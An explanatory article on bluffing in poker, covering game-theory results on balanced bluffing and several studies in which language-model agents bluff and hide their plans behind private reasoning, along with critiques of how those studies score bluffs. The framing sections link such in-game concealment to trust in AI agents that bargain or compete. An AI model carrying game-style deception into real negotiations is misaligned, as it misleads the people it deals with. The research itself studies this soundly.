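# Bluffing and concealment by language-model agents in poker and similar games, and what they mean for trust

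## Poker, and how a language model plays it

Poker is a family of card games in which players bet on cards that their opponents cannot see. A player can win by holding the best cards at the end, or by betting until everyone else folds (gives up the hand). A player with weak cards can therefore bluff, betting or raising to make opponents think the hand is strong and fold. The founders of game theory used poker to illustrate their ideas, and computer scientists have been writing programs to play it for decades.

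Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now play poker too, although nobody built them to. Researchers run a model in a loop that describes the situation to it, carries out the action it chooses and shows it the result. A model run this way is called a language-model agent. Some of these agents bluff, hide their plans and abandon losing positions without being told to, which raises the question of how far people should trust them when they bargain or compete outside the game.

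### One hand of no-limit Texas Hold'em

Texas Hold'em is the most popular form of poker, and "no-limit" means that a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips. Much of the research uses the two-player version, called "heads-up". In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) pit language models against a specialised poker program under the usual research rules, which give each player 20,000 chips at the start of every hand. The betting below follows a sample hand from their instructions to the models; the players' names and the cards are only for illustration.

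Before anyone sees a card, Ann and Ben each make a forced bet. Ann posts the small blind of 50 chips and Ben posts the big blind of 100, and they swap these roles every hand. Each then receives two private cards. Ann has the queen and jack of hearts, and Ben has the ace and king of spades. Ann acts first. She can fold, which gives up her cards and any claim to the pot; call, which here means matching Ben's 100; or raise. She raises to 200, Ben raises to 800, and Ann calls, which brings the pot to 1,600.

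Three shared cards, called the flop, now go face up on the table: the king of hearts, the eight of hearts and the three of clubs. Ben acts first from here on, and he checks, meaning he passes without betting. Ann bets 1,600 and Ben calls, so the pot grows to 4,800. The fourth shared card, the turn, is the two of spades, and both players check. The fifth, the river, is the seven of diamonds, and both check again.

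They now reach the showdown, where each player makes the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the five on the table. From weakest to strongest, the hands are high card, one pair, two pair, three of a kind, straight (five ranks in sequence), flush (five cards of one suit), full house (three of one rank and two of another), four of a kind and straight flush. Ben has a pair of kings and Ann has no pair, so Ben takes the 4,800 chips, half of which were his own.

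Ann bet on the flop with the worse hand. If Ben had folded, she would have won the 1,600 chips already in the pot without having to show him her cards.

### Equity, ranges and win rates

A hand's equity is the share of the pot it would win on average if the dealer turned over all the remaining shared cards with no more betting. After the turn, Ann could win only if the river card was a heart, which would complete her flush. With both hands and the four shared cards known, 44 cards remain, and nine of them are hearts. Her equity is therefore 9/44, or about 20%, which is roughly 980 chips in a pot of 4,800.

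That calculation requires seeing both hands, which an experimenter can do but Ann cannot. She has to reason about Ben's range, meaning all the hands he could hold given how he has acted. There are 1,326 possible two-card hands. Suppose Ann knows that Ben makes that second raise only with a pair of tens or better, or with an ace and a king. Given the queen and jack in her own hand, he could have 40 hands. When the king of hearts appears on the flop, 33 remain, because Ben cannot be holding that card. Twelve of those are pairs of tens, jacks or queens, which now lose to anyone with a king and which Ben might well fold to a large bet. Ben can do the same kind of calculation about Ann.

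Ben won 24 big blinds on this hand. Researchers report results over many hands as big blinds won or lost per hundred hands, written bb/100. Some papers instead use thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand), and 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/hand. Provost and colleagues give a figure of about 5 bb/100 for strong professionals, which is an average gain of five chips a hand when the big blind is 100 chips. At the same stakes, a player who folds at every chance pays 50 and 100 chips on alternate hands and so loses 75 bb/100, minus whatever they win when the opponent folds first. In the benchmark, a program that did this lost 64.6 bb/100.

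An edge of five chips a hand is tiny beside a swing of 2,400, so luck can hide skill for a long time. Top professionals commonly lose money over as many as 10,000 hands through bad cards alone, according to Facebook AI (2019). Many studies therefore apply a correction called AIVAT, which subtracts an estimate of luck from the result. For example, if a player is dealt a very strong hand, AIVAT deducts what such a hand should be worth. With this correction, a study needs about a tenth as many hands to reach the same statistical confidence.

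### Two smaller games

Hold'em is too large to work out perfect play exactly. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) puts the two-player no-limit game at 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, compared with 10<sup>13</sup> for the version with fixed bet sizes. Researchers who want to compare an agent's choices with a known solution use miniature versions of poker.

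Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is played by two people with only a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player checks or bets one chip. If the first player bets, the second calls or folds. If the first player checks, the second can check or bet, and a bet requires the first player to call or fold. After a call or two checks, the higher card wins. With perfect play on both sides, the first player loses an average of one eighteenth of a chip per hand from having to act first.

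Leduc Hold'em keeps a little more of the full game. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) designed it in *Bayes' Bluff* with a deck of six cards, three ranks in each of two suits. Each player puts in one chip and receives one private card, and the first betting round has raises of two chips. The dealer then turns up one shared card, and the second round has raises of four. Each round allows at most two bets. A private card that pairs the shared card beats any unpaired one, so a hand can become stronger or weaker after the first round, as in hold'em.

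### One decision by a language-model agent

In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play 50 tournaments of 20 hands each at one table. They also published the templates for the prompts, the text each model receives, so readers can follow a single decision through.

Each request to a model begins with standing instructions that give the rules and the goal of maximising the model's chips over the long run. They include the sentence "Your reasoning is PRIVATE -- opponents cannot see it." They also advise the model to think in ranges, classify opponents by their statistics and consider how opponents perceive it. A second block, which the software rebuilds for every decision, lists the model's two cards, the shared cards, the pot, everyone's chips, the amount needed to call, the betting so far and the legal actions.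 It also includes how often each opponent has entered pots and raised, the model's earlier reasoning in the hand, and its saved notes.

In the third hand of the first tournament, Claude held two aces. The flop was the ten of diamonds with the four and two of hearts, the pot stood at $250, and only Gemini remained in the hand with Claude. Claude could check or bet at least $10. In its private reasoning, which a model writes before acting and the other players do not see, Claude listed what Gemini might hold, including a ten, a middling pair, or two hearts that could make a flush. It reasoned that a bet of about half the pot would collect chips from Gemini if it held a weaker pair, and make it pay to continue if it was drawing to a flush. Claude bet $130. Poker players call this a value bet, a bet made with a strong hand in the hope that a player with a weaker one will call.

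The model replies in a fixed format with two or three sentences of reasoning, one legal action, and an amount. If the reply is garbled, the software tries to recover an action from it and, failing that, checks or folds for the model. It also folds for any model that takes longer than two minutes. A fold in the records is therefore not always the model's choice.

After the hand, the researchers use another prompt to show the model what happened and let it rewrite its notes, a single text of up to 16,000 characters. They tell it to keep profiles of its opponents and lessons about its own image at the table, and to leave out individual hands. The model does not change between hands, so it can carry forward what it learns about an opponent only through these notes. It is unclear how much the notes help. Singla and colleagues ran ten matched pairs of sessions for each of three models, with and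 without notes from an earlier tournament. With the notes, GPT finished with about 115 more chips per session and Kimi with about 109 fewer, but with so few sessions either difference could be chance.

Other researchers build the loop differently, which affects what an agent's play can show. Provost and colleagues keep no notes, treat every hand as a fresh start and ask for only a sentence or two of reasoning. In *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), by contrast, software labels the situation, inserts relevant passages from a library of advice by expert players and narrows the list of actions before the model chooses. This cut the tested models' losses by about half or slightly more. Good and bad plays by such an agent are due partly to the model and partly to the people who wrote the advice.

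### The specialised programs

Poker programs existed long before language models played the game. The first serious ones, from the late 1990s, followed hand-written rules and never came close to matching the best human players. Later programs beat professionals by calculating how to play.

Their target was an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side's loss is the other's gain, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, provided the players take turns in each seat. Such a strategy is usually mixed, meaning it chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities. The standard way to find one is counterfactual regret minimisation, which Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* explains step by step. The program begins by playing at random against copies of itself. After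 each simulated hand, it reviews one player's decisions and works out how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called the "regret", and from then on picks actions with higher regret more often. Over enough rounds of a two-player game, the average of all these strategies approaches an equilibrium. If betting some weak hands earns more than always giving them up, the regrets for those bets rise and the program bluffs, without anyone having to write a rule about bluffing.

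A program cannot work out how to play one situation in isolation. Brown and Sandholm show why with a game they devised. A coin lands, and only the first player sees it. She can sell it, gaining 50 cents for heads and paying 50 cents for tails, or she can make the second player guess, winning a dollar if he is wrong and losing one if he is right. His best plan is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails the rest. If the two sale prices were swapped, he should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the rules and payoffs for guessing stay the same. The swap changes which coins she would rather sell, and so what he can infer from her refusal to sell. Likewise, the meaning of a bet in poker depends on what the bettor would have done with other cards.

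Libratus dealt with this by computing a coarse strategy for the whole game in advance, then refining it for the situations that came up in play. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes its 120,000-hand match against four leading professionals in January 2017. Libratus won by 14.7 bb/100, according to Communications of the ACM. In 2019, Pluribus played five professionals at a time and won 48 mbb/hand, or 4.8 bb/100, over 10,000 hands, after the correction for luck. Computing its advance strategy took 12,400 processor-core hours, against around 15 million for Libratus, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). The mathematical guarantee no longer holds with six players, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength is its results.

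Before each action, Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could hold, balances bluffs against bets with strong hands, and then looks up the action for its actual cards. It keeps no profile of its opponents and does not adjust to them. A language-model agent instead starts from the two cards in its prompt and reasons in words, drawing on its training text, which Li and colleagues say includes strategy books, forum discussions and the output of equilibrium programs. It may also adapt its play to a particular opponent. The calculating programs were still stronger in March 2026, when every language model that Provost and colleagues tested lost to theirs.

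### What a player knows and what it shows

In chess, both players see the whole position, though they can still hide their plans. In poker, players base each decision on the shared cards, the betting so far, and their own hidden cards. Opponents have to infer those hidden cards from the bets, so a player who always bets big with strong hands and small with weak ones reveals how strong each hand is.

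Players often can't check the inference, because a hand that ends in a fold usually ends with the cards unseen. Southey and colleagues count this among the main obstacles to building a model of how a particular opponent plays. Their method can match the bets to the cards when a hand reaches a showdown, but after a fold it has to add up the probabilities over every hand the opponent might have held, so it gets less information.

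The software records every card and saves each action with the agent's private reasoning, so a researcher can compare what an agent held and wrote with what its opponents saw. *Poker Arena* produced 9,115 such actions. In the hand with the aces, Gemini saw only a bet of $130. The same bet made with a seven and a six would have looked identical to Gemini, but the log would have recorded a different hand and, presumably, different reasoning.

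## What a bluff is and why sound play needs it

A bluff is a bet or raise meant to make a weak hand look strong so that opponents fold. Ann's bet on the flop in the sample hand was a kind of bluff. A value bet, such as Claude's $130 with two aces, is meant to get opponents to call.

Poker players would call Ann's bet a semi-bluff, a bet with a weak hand that may improve, because she could still make a flush. That chance reduces her average loss when the bet is called. Suppose she had bet the size of the pot, 4,800 chips, on the turn, and Ben had called with no betting afterwards. A hand with no chance of winning would have lost 4,800. Hers would have won 9,600 (the pot plus Ben's call) with nine of the 44 possible river cards and lost 4,800 with the other 35, for an average loss of about 1,850.

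Players can also hide strength by slow-playing, which means checking or just calling with a strong hand so that opponents stay in and put more chips into the pot. *Bayesian Poker* (2013), which describes an early poker program, calls this "sandbagging" and counts it as a form of bluffing because both misrepresent the strength of a hand. Most players distinguish between the two. The definition of a bluff also depends on the player's purpose. Someone who bets a weak hand because they mistake it for a strong one is making an error rather than bluffing, even if the recorded cards and bets are the same as in a bluff.

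John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) founded game theory, gave two motives for bluffing. The first is to give "a (false) impression of strength in (real) weakness" (quoted in Guazzini and Vilone, 2009, *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games*). The second is to give a false impression of weakness when the player is really strong. This second motive is the main reason good players bluff, and it works over many hands. Opponents who know that a player sometimes bluffs will also doubt that player's bets on strong hands, and will sometimes pay to see the cards.

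### How often to bluff and how often to call

The last round of betting is the easiest to analyse, because no further cards can change who is ahead. *The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, studies a simple version. One player, the bettor, has a hand that is certain to win or certain to lose, and knows which. The other, the caller, knows only how likely each is. The bettor can check, in which case the stronger hand takes the pot, or bet a fixed amount, in which case the caller calls or folds.

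Write *P* for the pot before the bet and *B* for the bet. A caller risks *B* to win *P* + *B*, the pot and the bettor's chips. If a share *q* of the bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

*q*(*P* + *B*) − (1 − *q*)*B*.

Folding earns nothing, so calling and folding are equally good when calling also earns nothing on average. This happens when the share of bluffs is *q* = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*). The caller should always fold if the share is lower and always call if it is higher. If the bettor bluffs at exactly this share, the caller can't profit from knowing it.

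The caller can do the same to the bettor. A bluff risks *B* to win *P*. If the caller calls a share *c* of the time, a bluff earns on average

(1 − *c*)*P* − *cB*,

which is zero at *c* = *P*/(*P* + *B*). If the caller calls less often than this, the bettor can profit by bluffing with every losing hand. Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, note that players know this figure as the "minimum defense frequency" and that many strong players rely on it against strangers.

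Bigger bets allow a larger share of bluffs. When the bet is half the pot, a quarter of bets should be bluffs and the caller should call two thirds of the time. When the bet equals the pot, a third should be bluffs and the caller should call half the time. When it is twice the pot, two fifths should be bluffs and the caller should call a third of the time. The share of bluffs stays below half at any bet size.

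The calling formula rests on two assumptions that don't always hold: that a losing hand is worth nothing if the bettor checks, and that the caller has enough hands worth calling with. Ganzfried and Chiswick solved 100,000 small games with a ten-card deck, random probabilities of being dealt each card and a pot-sized bet. The single calling frequency that best fitted the solutions was 46.6%, slightly below the formula's 50%. The caller should call less often the more the bettor's range outranks their own, and never if they always hold the lowest card against the highest.

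### What it costs never to bluff

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the bet is fixed at 100, and the bettor holds the certain winner half the time and the certain loser half the time. The bettor should bet every winner and half of the losers, so that a third of the bets are bluffs. The caller should call half the time. The table shows the bettor's average winnings per hand from this balanced play, from never bluffing, and from bluffing every losing hand. It treats the 100 chips already in the pot as belonging to neither player.

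| Bettor's play with losing hands | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Bluffs half of them | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Bluffs all of them | 100 | 75 | 50 |

In the middle cell, the caller calls half the time. A winning hand collects 100 chips from a fold and 200 from a call, an average of 150. A bluff gains or loses 100 equally often, and a losing hand that the bettor checks earns nothing, so losing hands average zero. Since half of the hands are winners, the overall average is 75.

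A bettor who never bluffs at first earns 100 chips a hand against someone who calls every bet. But the bettor wins every showdown after a call, so a caller who is paying attention will learn to fold. The bettor then collects only the pot, and only with winning hands, which comes to 50 chips a hand, a third less than balanced play guarantees.

Against a caller who calls half the time, the bluffs themselves earn nothing, and all 75 chips come from the winning hands. Bluffing helps because a caller who folds to every bet now gives up chips, which is the second of von Neumann and Morgenstern's motives. Bluffing too often is just as bad, since a bettor who bluffs with every losing hand also falls to 50 chips once the caller learns to call.

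The difference comes from what the caller can infer. Before any betting, the caller knows there is a one in two chance that the bettor holds the winning hand. A bet from a balanced player raises that chance to two in three, while a bet from someone who never bluffs makes it certain. The balanced player's bet is still evidence of a strong hand, but it leaves enough doubt that the caller cannot profit from that evidence. In this small game, both kinds of bettor check only when they hold the losing hand, so the caller can always infer a losing hand from a check.

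In a full game, a player who never bluffs also does worse with hands that are good but not unbeatable. *PokerBench* (2025) gives the example of a player who bets all their chips only with a pair of aces, the best starting hand. An opponent who notices can fold everything except aces, so the player's best hand wins almost nothing. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) describes the same problem for a player who makes very large bets with a range of strong hands and no bluffs. The opponent can fold everything that does not beat half of those hands, so the weaker half lose money by betting.

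How much to bluff still depends on the hands a player is likely to hold. In Ferguson and Ferguson's game, with the same pot-sized bet, if at least two thirds of the bettor's hands are winners, the bettor should bet every hand and the caller should always fold. If only a quarter are winners, the bettor should bluff with one losing hand in six, a figure *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* also calculates. Bluffs are still a third of all bets, but the bettor makes fewer of them because there are fewer strong bets to hide them among.

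An extra round of betting calls for many more bluffs. Ferguson and Ferguson work out the case in which the bettor can bet the size of the pot and, if called, bet the size of the new, larger pot. If the bettor has a winning hand a quarter of the time, they should start a bluff with five of every 12 losing hands and continue with two fifths of those in the second round. Five in every nine first-round bets are therefore bluffs. The caller can't easily punish this, because a call in the first round may only lead to a bigger bet in the second.

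### Bluffing in Kuhn poker

The bettor in these examples knows who will win, which real players seldom do. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, removes that advantage and can still be solved by hand. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* gives every equilibrium strategy for it.

In equilibrium, the first player can bet the jack, which cannot win a showdown, with any probability *a* from 0 to 1/3, but must then bet the king three times as often. They always check the queen, then call a bet with probability *a* + 1/3. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. After a check, they always bet the king, bluff with the jack a third of the time and check the queen. Facing a bet, they call with the king, fold the jack and call with the queen a third of the time.

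These numbers follow from the formulas in the larger example. The pot is two chips and the bet is one, so bluffs should make up 1/(2 + 2), or a quarter, of the bets. That is one jack for every three kings, which matches both the first player's ratio of *a* to 3*a* and the second player's ratio of bluffs to bets with the king. A bluff should be called 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds, of the time. When the first player bluffs with the jack, the second player is equally likely to hold the king, which always calls, or the queen, which calls a third of the time, so the bluff is called two thirds of the time overall.

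If *a* is zero, the first player never bluffs and still plays perfectly, but they must also never open with a bet on the king. They check with all three cards, so the check reveals nothing about their hand, and they call with the king if the second player bets. A player who avoids bluffing this way hides strength instead by checking the king, which Kuhn called "underbidding" and is also known as slow-playing.

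A first player who always bets the king and never the jack does worse, because the second player can fold the queen to every bet. By Kuhn's table of payoffs, a first player who bets this way and calls with the queen at the best frequency can guarantee losing no more than 1/9 of a chip per hand on average, double the 1/18 lost under perfect play.

Kuhn worked out how bluffing changes with the size of the bet relative to the opening chip. If the bet is smaller than the chip, the first player has only one sound strategy, which requires always betting the king and also bluffing. If the bet is between one and two times the chip, the first player never bluffs and always slow-plays the king, while the second player still bluffs. If the bet is exactly twice the chip, there is an equilibrium in which neither player bluffs. With only three cards, a player bluffing with the jack faces the king half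 the time, and at that bet size the bluff can't make a profit. So whether a game with hidden cards requires bluffing depends on the sizes of the pot and the bet, and on how often the opponent holds a strong hand.

### Which weak hands to bluff

Von Neumann's own model of poker replaces cards with numbers. Each player puts in one chip and receives a random number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. The first player checks or bets, and the second calls or folds if the first bets. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, give the solution for a bet of two chips, the size of the pot. The first player bets with any number above 7/9 or below 1/9, and otherwise checks. The second player calls with any number above 5/9. The bets below 1/9 are bluffs, and they again make up a third of all bets. The first player gains an average of 1/9 of a chip per hand.

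It is better to bluff with the very worst hands than with middling ones. A middling hand can win a showdown if the player checks, whereas a bluff loses to nearly any call no matter how bad the hand is, so bluffing with the worst hands gives up the least. The mathematician Émile Borel had earlier studied a version in which a player who does not bet must fold, so a weak hand can win only by betting. Ferguson and Ferguson show that the first player in this version does best to bluff with the better of the weak hands, in case the opponent mistakenly calls with something worse.

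*von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks* (2024) contrasts the two roles in von Neumann's model. The caller follows what the paper calls "honest common sense", calling above some cutoff and folding below it. A bettor who played the same way, betting above a cutoff and checking below it, would lose the whole advantage of going first. If the caller knows that the bettor bets only the top two ninths of hands, the caller can fold everything outside the top four twenty-sevenths, about 15%. This leaves the bettor about 0.016 of a chip per hand worse off than never betting. At any other cutoff, too, betting without bluffing is worse than checking every hand if the caller knows the bettor never bluffs.

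In this model, the player bluffs with every number below 1/9, without randomizing, and opponents stay uncertain only because they can't see the number. Norman shows in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that this changes when the bettor can choose among many bet sizes, and constructs an equilibrium in which a bettor with a low hand must choose at random. Small decks have a similar effect. In Ganzfried and Chiswick's game with ten equally likely cards, where the second player may also bet after a check, the first player's equilibrium strategy is to bluff with the two half the time, bet the nine, and check everything else, including the ten, the best card, which the player slow-plays.

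In hold'em, the choice of bluff also depends on which cards the opponent cannot have. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* gives an example with three spades among the shared cards. The three of spades and two of clubs is exactly as bad a hand as the three and two of clubs, but it is the better bluff. If the bluffer holds the three of spades, the opponent cannot have a flush that uses that card, and so is a little less likely to be strong.

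### Bluffing with and without a view of the opponent

In equilibrium bluffing, a player works out the right share of bluffs from the pot, the bet and their own range, so the share is the same against a timid opponent as against a reckless one. Guazzini and Vilone (2013), in *Bluffing as a Rational Strategy in a Simple Poker-Like Game Model*, point out that an opponent gains no advantage even from discovering an optimal strategy. In the example with 100 chips in the pot, the bettor could announce "I bluff with half of my losing hands" and would still earn 75.

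Pluribus bluffs in this way, without profiling its opponents. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) describes such bluffing as a by-product of optimal play, not psychological manipulation. On this account, the purpose in the definition of a bluff refers to how the bet makes money, by getting better hands to fold, and the player need not think about what the opponent believes.

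Researchers measure how far a strategy falls short of this safety by its exploitability, which is how much it loses to an opponent who knows the strategy and plays the best response to it. *StratFormer* (2026), a study of programs that adapt to their opponents, measures this loss relative to equilibrium. In the example, exploitability is zero for balanced play and 25 chips a hand for either never bluffing or always bluffing.

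Equilibrium play is safe, but *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains a poker agent to take advantage of weak play, notes that it gives up extra winnings against opponents who are not at equilibrium themselves. Suppose the caller is too cautious and calls only 40% of the time. Each bluff now gains 100 chips in six cases out of ten and loses 100 in the other four, for an average profit of 20. A bettor who notices this should bluff with every losing hand, which earns 80 chips a hand, while balanced play still earns 75. If the caller is too curious and calls 60% of the time, each bluff loses 20 on average, and the bettor can earn 80 by never bluffing. Adjusting to the opponent in this way is called exploitative bluffing, and the right amount depends on an opponent model, the player's recorded or inferred view of how a particular opponent plays.

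An exploitative player who misjudges the opponent can lose more than they stood to gain. The bettor who bluffs with every loser makes five extra chips if the caller is cautious, but gives up 25 if the caller has started to call every time. In *CEO-Poker*, an undergraduate thesis, Li (2026) calls the best answer to an estimated strategy "brittle" for this reason. Li's system mixes safe and exploitative play. It did not beat Slumbot, a strong program that plays close to equilibrium, but it won much more than Slumbot did from opponents with clear weaknesses. According to *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024), many poker programs start with a plan close to equilibrium, which players call "game theory optimal" or "GTO", and adjust it as they gather data on an opponent.

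Never bluffing is the best strategy against someone who calls everything, and it earned 100 chips a hand in the table. It becomes a weakness when a player sticks to it regardless of the opponent.

A language-model agent could bluff for either reason. The *Poker Arena* prompts include statistics and notes that an agent could use for exploitative play, but a model can also bet a weak hand because its training text recommends it in that situation. A single bluff does not show which reason applied. Better evidence would be whether the agent bluffs more against opponents who fold too often and less against those who call too much.

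## Telling a bluff from a mistake

When a log shows that a player bet all their chips with a losing hand, the player may have been bluffing or may have thought the hand was winning. *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*, a blog post by backnotprop (2026), reports a clear case of the mistake. Jev, a commercial model built to choose between options, held a straight when the shared cards included three spades. The blogger told it the opponent's exact cards, which made a flush that beat the straight. In all five runs, Jev answered that it was ahead and bet 89.5 big blinds into a pot of 22.5.

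The cards alone don't show whether a play was a bluff or a mistake, because a bluff also depends on what the player believes and intends. Some researchers define bluffing only by the cards and bets. Others look for evidence of the agent's beliefs and intentions in what it writes.

### Defining a bluff by cards and bets

Začiragić and colleagues had to define bluffing by behaviour because the two programs they studied produce no text. The first, a deep Q-network (DQN), learns from experience how much each action tends to earn and picks the one with the highest estimate. The second uses counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the method behind many strong poker programs. The programs played 100,000 training games of Leduc Hold'em against each other, then another 100,000 for analysis. The researchers used a full deck of 52 cards instead of the usual six, and broke ties by suit.

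The first definition counts a raise as an attempted bluff if the player's private card is a nine or lower and does not pair the shared card. The bluff succeeds if the opponent folds immediately. This definition is easy to apply, but it counts too many raises as bluffs. Before the betting starts, an eight is exactly an average hand, and a nine is better than average because it outranks 28 of the 51 cards the opponent could hold.

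The second definition is statistical, and a raise must pass two tests. The hand must be weaker than an observer would expect, on average, from a player who raised in that situation. Raising must also have a higher expected value than checking or calling. In symbols, a raise with hand *h* is a bluff if

*s*(*h*) < E[*s*(*h*′)] and *u*(*h*, raise) > *u*(*h*, check or call),

where *s* is the strength of a hand, *h*′ stands for the hands the observer thinks the player might hold, E is the average over them, and *u* is expected winnings. The first test is for misrepresentation, and the second is meant to exclude blunders.

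Taken literally, this definition also misclassifies some bets. A player who raises only with a pair of aces or a pair of kings would be "bluffing" with every pair of kings, because kings are below average for that raise. The second test excludes some textbook bluffs because it requires a bluff to earn more than a check. In the earlier example with 100 chips in the pot, a bluff against a player who calls half the time earns nothing on average, the same as a check. A player who mistakes a weak hand for a strong one also passes both tests whenever raising happens to be the better play.

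The researchers could not feasibly compute an observer's full beliefs, so they approximated the first test using data from the games. For each situation, they averaged the strength of the hands players raised with, and counted a raise as misrepresentation if the hand was more than half a standard deviation below that average. They handled pairs and unpaired hands separately. Where more than 70% of the raises were made with pairs, they counted every raise without a pair as misrepresentation. For the second test, they used payoffs instead of expected values.

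The CFR program bluffed more often than the DQN by both definitions. Under the threshold definition, 36% of the CFR program's bluffs succeeded, compared with 34% of the DQN's. Under the statistical definition, the figures were 37% and 39%. Začiragić and colleagues suggest that CFR has to bluff to stay unpredictable, while a DQN bluffs only when it estimates that bluffing will be profitable.

An earlier undergraduate thesis makes that explanation less convincing. *Bluffing tendencies in Leduc Hold’em* (Začiragić, 2025) used the six-card deck, 10,000 training games, and a simpler rule that counted any raise with an unpaired jack or queen as a bluff. Its DQN bluffed far more than CFR. The thesis also attributes the difference to the two methods, but argues that the DQN bluffs more because it pursues reward and CFR bluffs less because it is cautious. The deck, the amount of training and the rule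 all differed between the two studies, so it is hard to tell which of them reversed the result.

Many of the CFR program's "bluffs" may also have been ordinary raises with middling hands. Sound players usually prefer to bluff with their worst hands, but by the threshold rule, the program's bluffs were most common with sevens, eights and nines, the strongest cards that the rule counts as weak. In the thesis, CFR's bluffs were mostly with queens and seldom with jacks, although a jack is as likely as a queen to pair the shared card. Začiragić acknowledges that the rule might have picked up some noise.

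### Poker Arena's bluffing score

A language-model agent explains its bets in writing, so researchers can study its explanations as well as its cards. Singla and colleagues used these explanations to score the bluffing of seven models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-max and Kimi K2. Each model started each of the 50 tournaments with $1,000, and the blinds rose every five hands, from $5 and $10 to $50 and $100. Over the 1,000 hands, Claude won $15,730 and Grok won $3,705. DeepSeek, GPT, Gemini and Qwen each lost between $937 and $2,785, and Kimi lost $12,558. Only Claude's gain and Kimi's loss were clearly too large to be explained by luck.

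The bluffing score starts from the cards. At each decision, the software deals out the remaining shared cards at random 1,000 times to estimate the player's equity. Any bet or raise after the flop with equity below 35% counts as an attempted bluff. The score then adds up four weighted parts. Grok came first, with 0.827 out of 1:

| Part of the score | Weight | Grok's result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
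| Bluffs that made every opponent fold | 0.40 | 4 of 6 | 0.267 |
| Bluffs where the written reasoning showed the agent knew its hand was weak | 0.25 | 6 of 6 | 0.250 |
| Bluffs made on favourable boards | 0.20 | 5 of 6 | 0.167 |
| Half the rate of weak calls, divided by the rate of bluffs | 0.15 | 0.955 | 0.143 |

For the last row, Grok made 10.5% of its calls after the flop with equity below 35%, and 5.5% of its bets and raises were bluffs. Half of 0.105, divided by 0.055, is 0.955.

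Grok's score is based on six bluffs, but Singla and colleagues require at least 20 for full confidence. Four successes in six attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 30% to 90%. If one more opponent had called, Grok's score would have been 0.067 points lower. Some bluffs may also be missing, because the software did not record equity in the early sessions.

Two of the score's four parts have little to do with skill at bluffing. A board counts as favourable if it contains an ace, king or queen, a pair, or three cards of one suit, or if no card is higher than a nine. About 83% of all possible flops qualify, so a player who bluffed at random would roughly match Grok's five out of six. The calling part rewards weak calls and penalises frequent bluffs. If Grok had bluffed twice as often and just as well, its score would have fallen to about 0.755, and a model that never bluffed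 could still earn 0.15.

Singla and colleagues use a second language model as a judge to measure intent. The judge sees the cards, the equity and the agent's reasoning, and decides whether the player showed "awareness that their hand was weak", but not whether the player wanted anyone to fold. A player can know that a hand is weak and bet it for some other reason, or for none. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that held a ten and a three, reasoned correctly that the hand was not strong and that folding was best, and then raised. Singla and colleagues' judge would probably have classed that raise as intentional, though nothing in the reasoning points to a plan to bluff.

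Singla and colleagues also identify the judge inconsistently. In the main text, they write that it came from a model family with no competitor in the tournament, but in the appendix they name GPT-5.4-mini, and GPT-5.4 was one of the seven players. Language models tend to favour text from their own family, so GPT's score is hard to compare with the others. Any such favouritism should have helped GPT, however, so it would not explain Grok's lead.

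### Hands that the definitions get wrong

Singla and colleagues present one hand as an example of Grok's bluffing. Grok held the ace of hearts and the eight of clubs, and the flop was the two and ten of diamonds and the three of spades. Grok bet $40 and DeepSeek called. The turn was the two of clubs. Grok bet $105 and DeepSeek folded. Grok had described its hand as "air", poker slang for a worthless hand, and reasoned that cautious players fold to repeated bets.

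But DeepSeek held the king and jack of clubs, so Grok was ahead the whole time. After the turn, DeepSeek could win only if the river was a king or a jack, which is six of the 44 remaining cards. That gave Grok 86% equity, far above the 35% cutoff. Grok could not see DeepSeek's cards, but its ace beat just over half of the hands an opponent could hold on that flop. The bet was not a bluff by Singla and colleagues' own definition, although they write that the hand contributes to Grok's bluffing score. Grok still intended to bluff, since it thought it had nothing and bet to make DeepSeek fold, and it was wrong only about who was ahead.

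An agent can also misread the cards and still be right that its hand is weak. In an example from Provost and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 held the nine of diamonds and the seven of spades. They list the board as the eight of diamonds, four of clubs, three of spades, king of spades and five of diamonds. Claude reasoned as if the board were two kings, a four and a three, with one card still to come. It called its hand "complete air" and considered bluffing that it had a king, but decided to check.

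If Claude had bet, it would have been bluffing, because it had no pair, knew its hand was weak, and wanted the opponent to fold. The bluff would also have been poorly planned, because Claude had misread the board. A player with a king would have had three of a kind on the board Claude imagined, but had only a pair on the real one. A bet can therefore be both a bluff and a mistake. Jev's all-in bet was not a bluff, because Jev wrongly believed it was winning.

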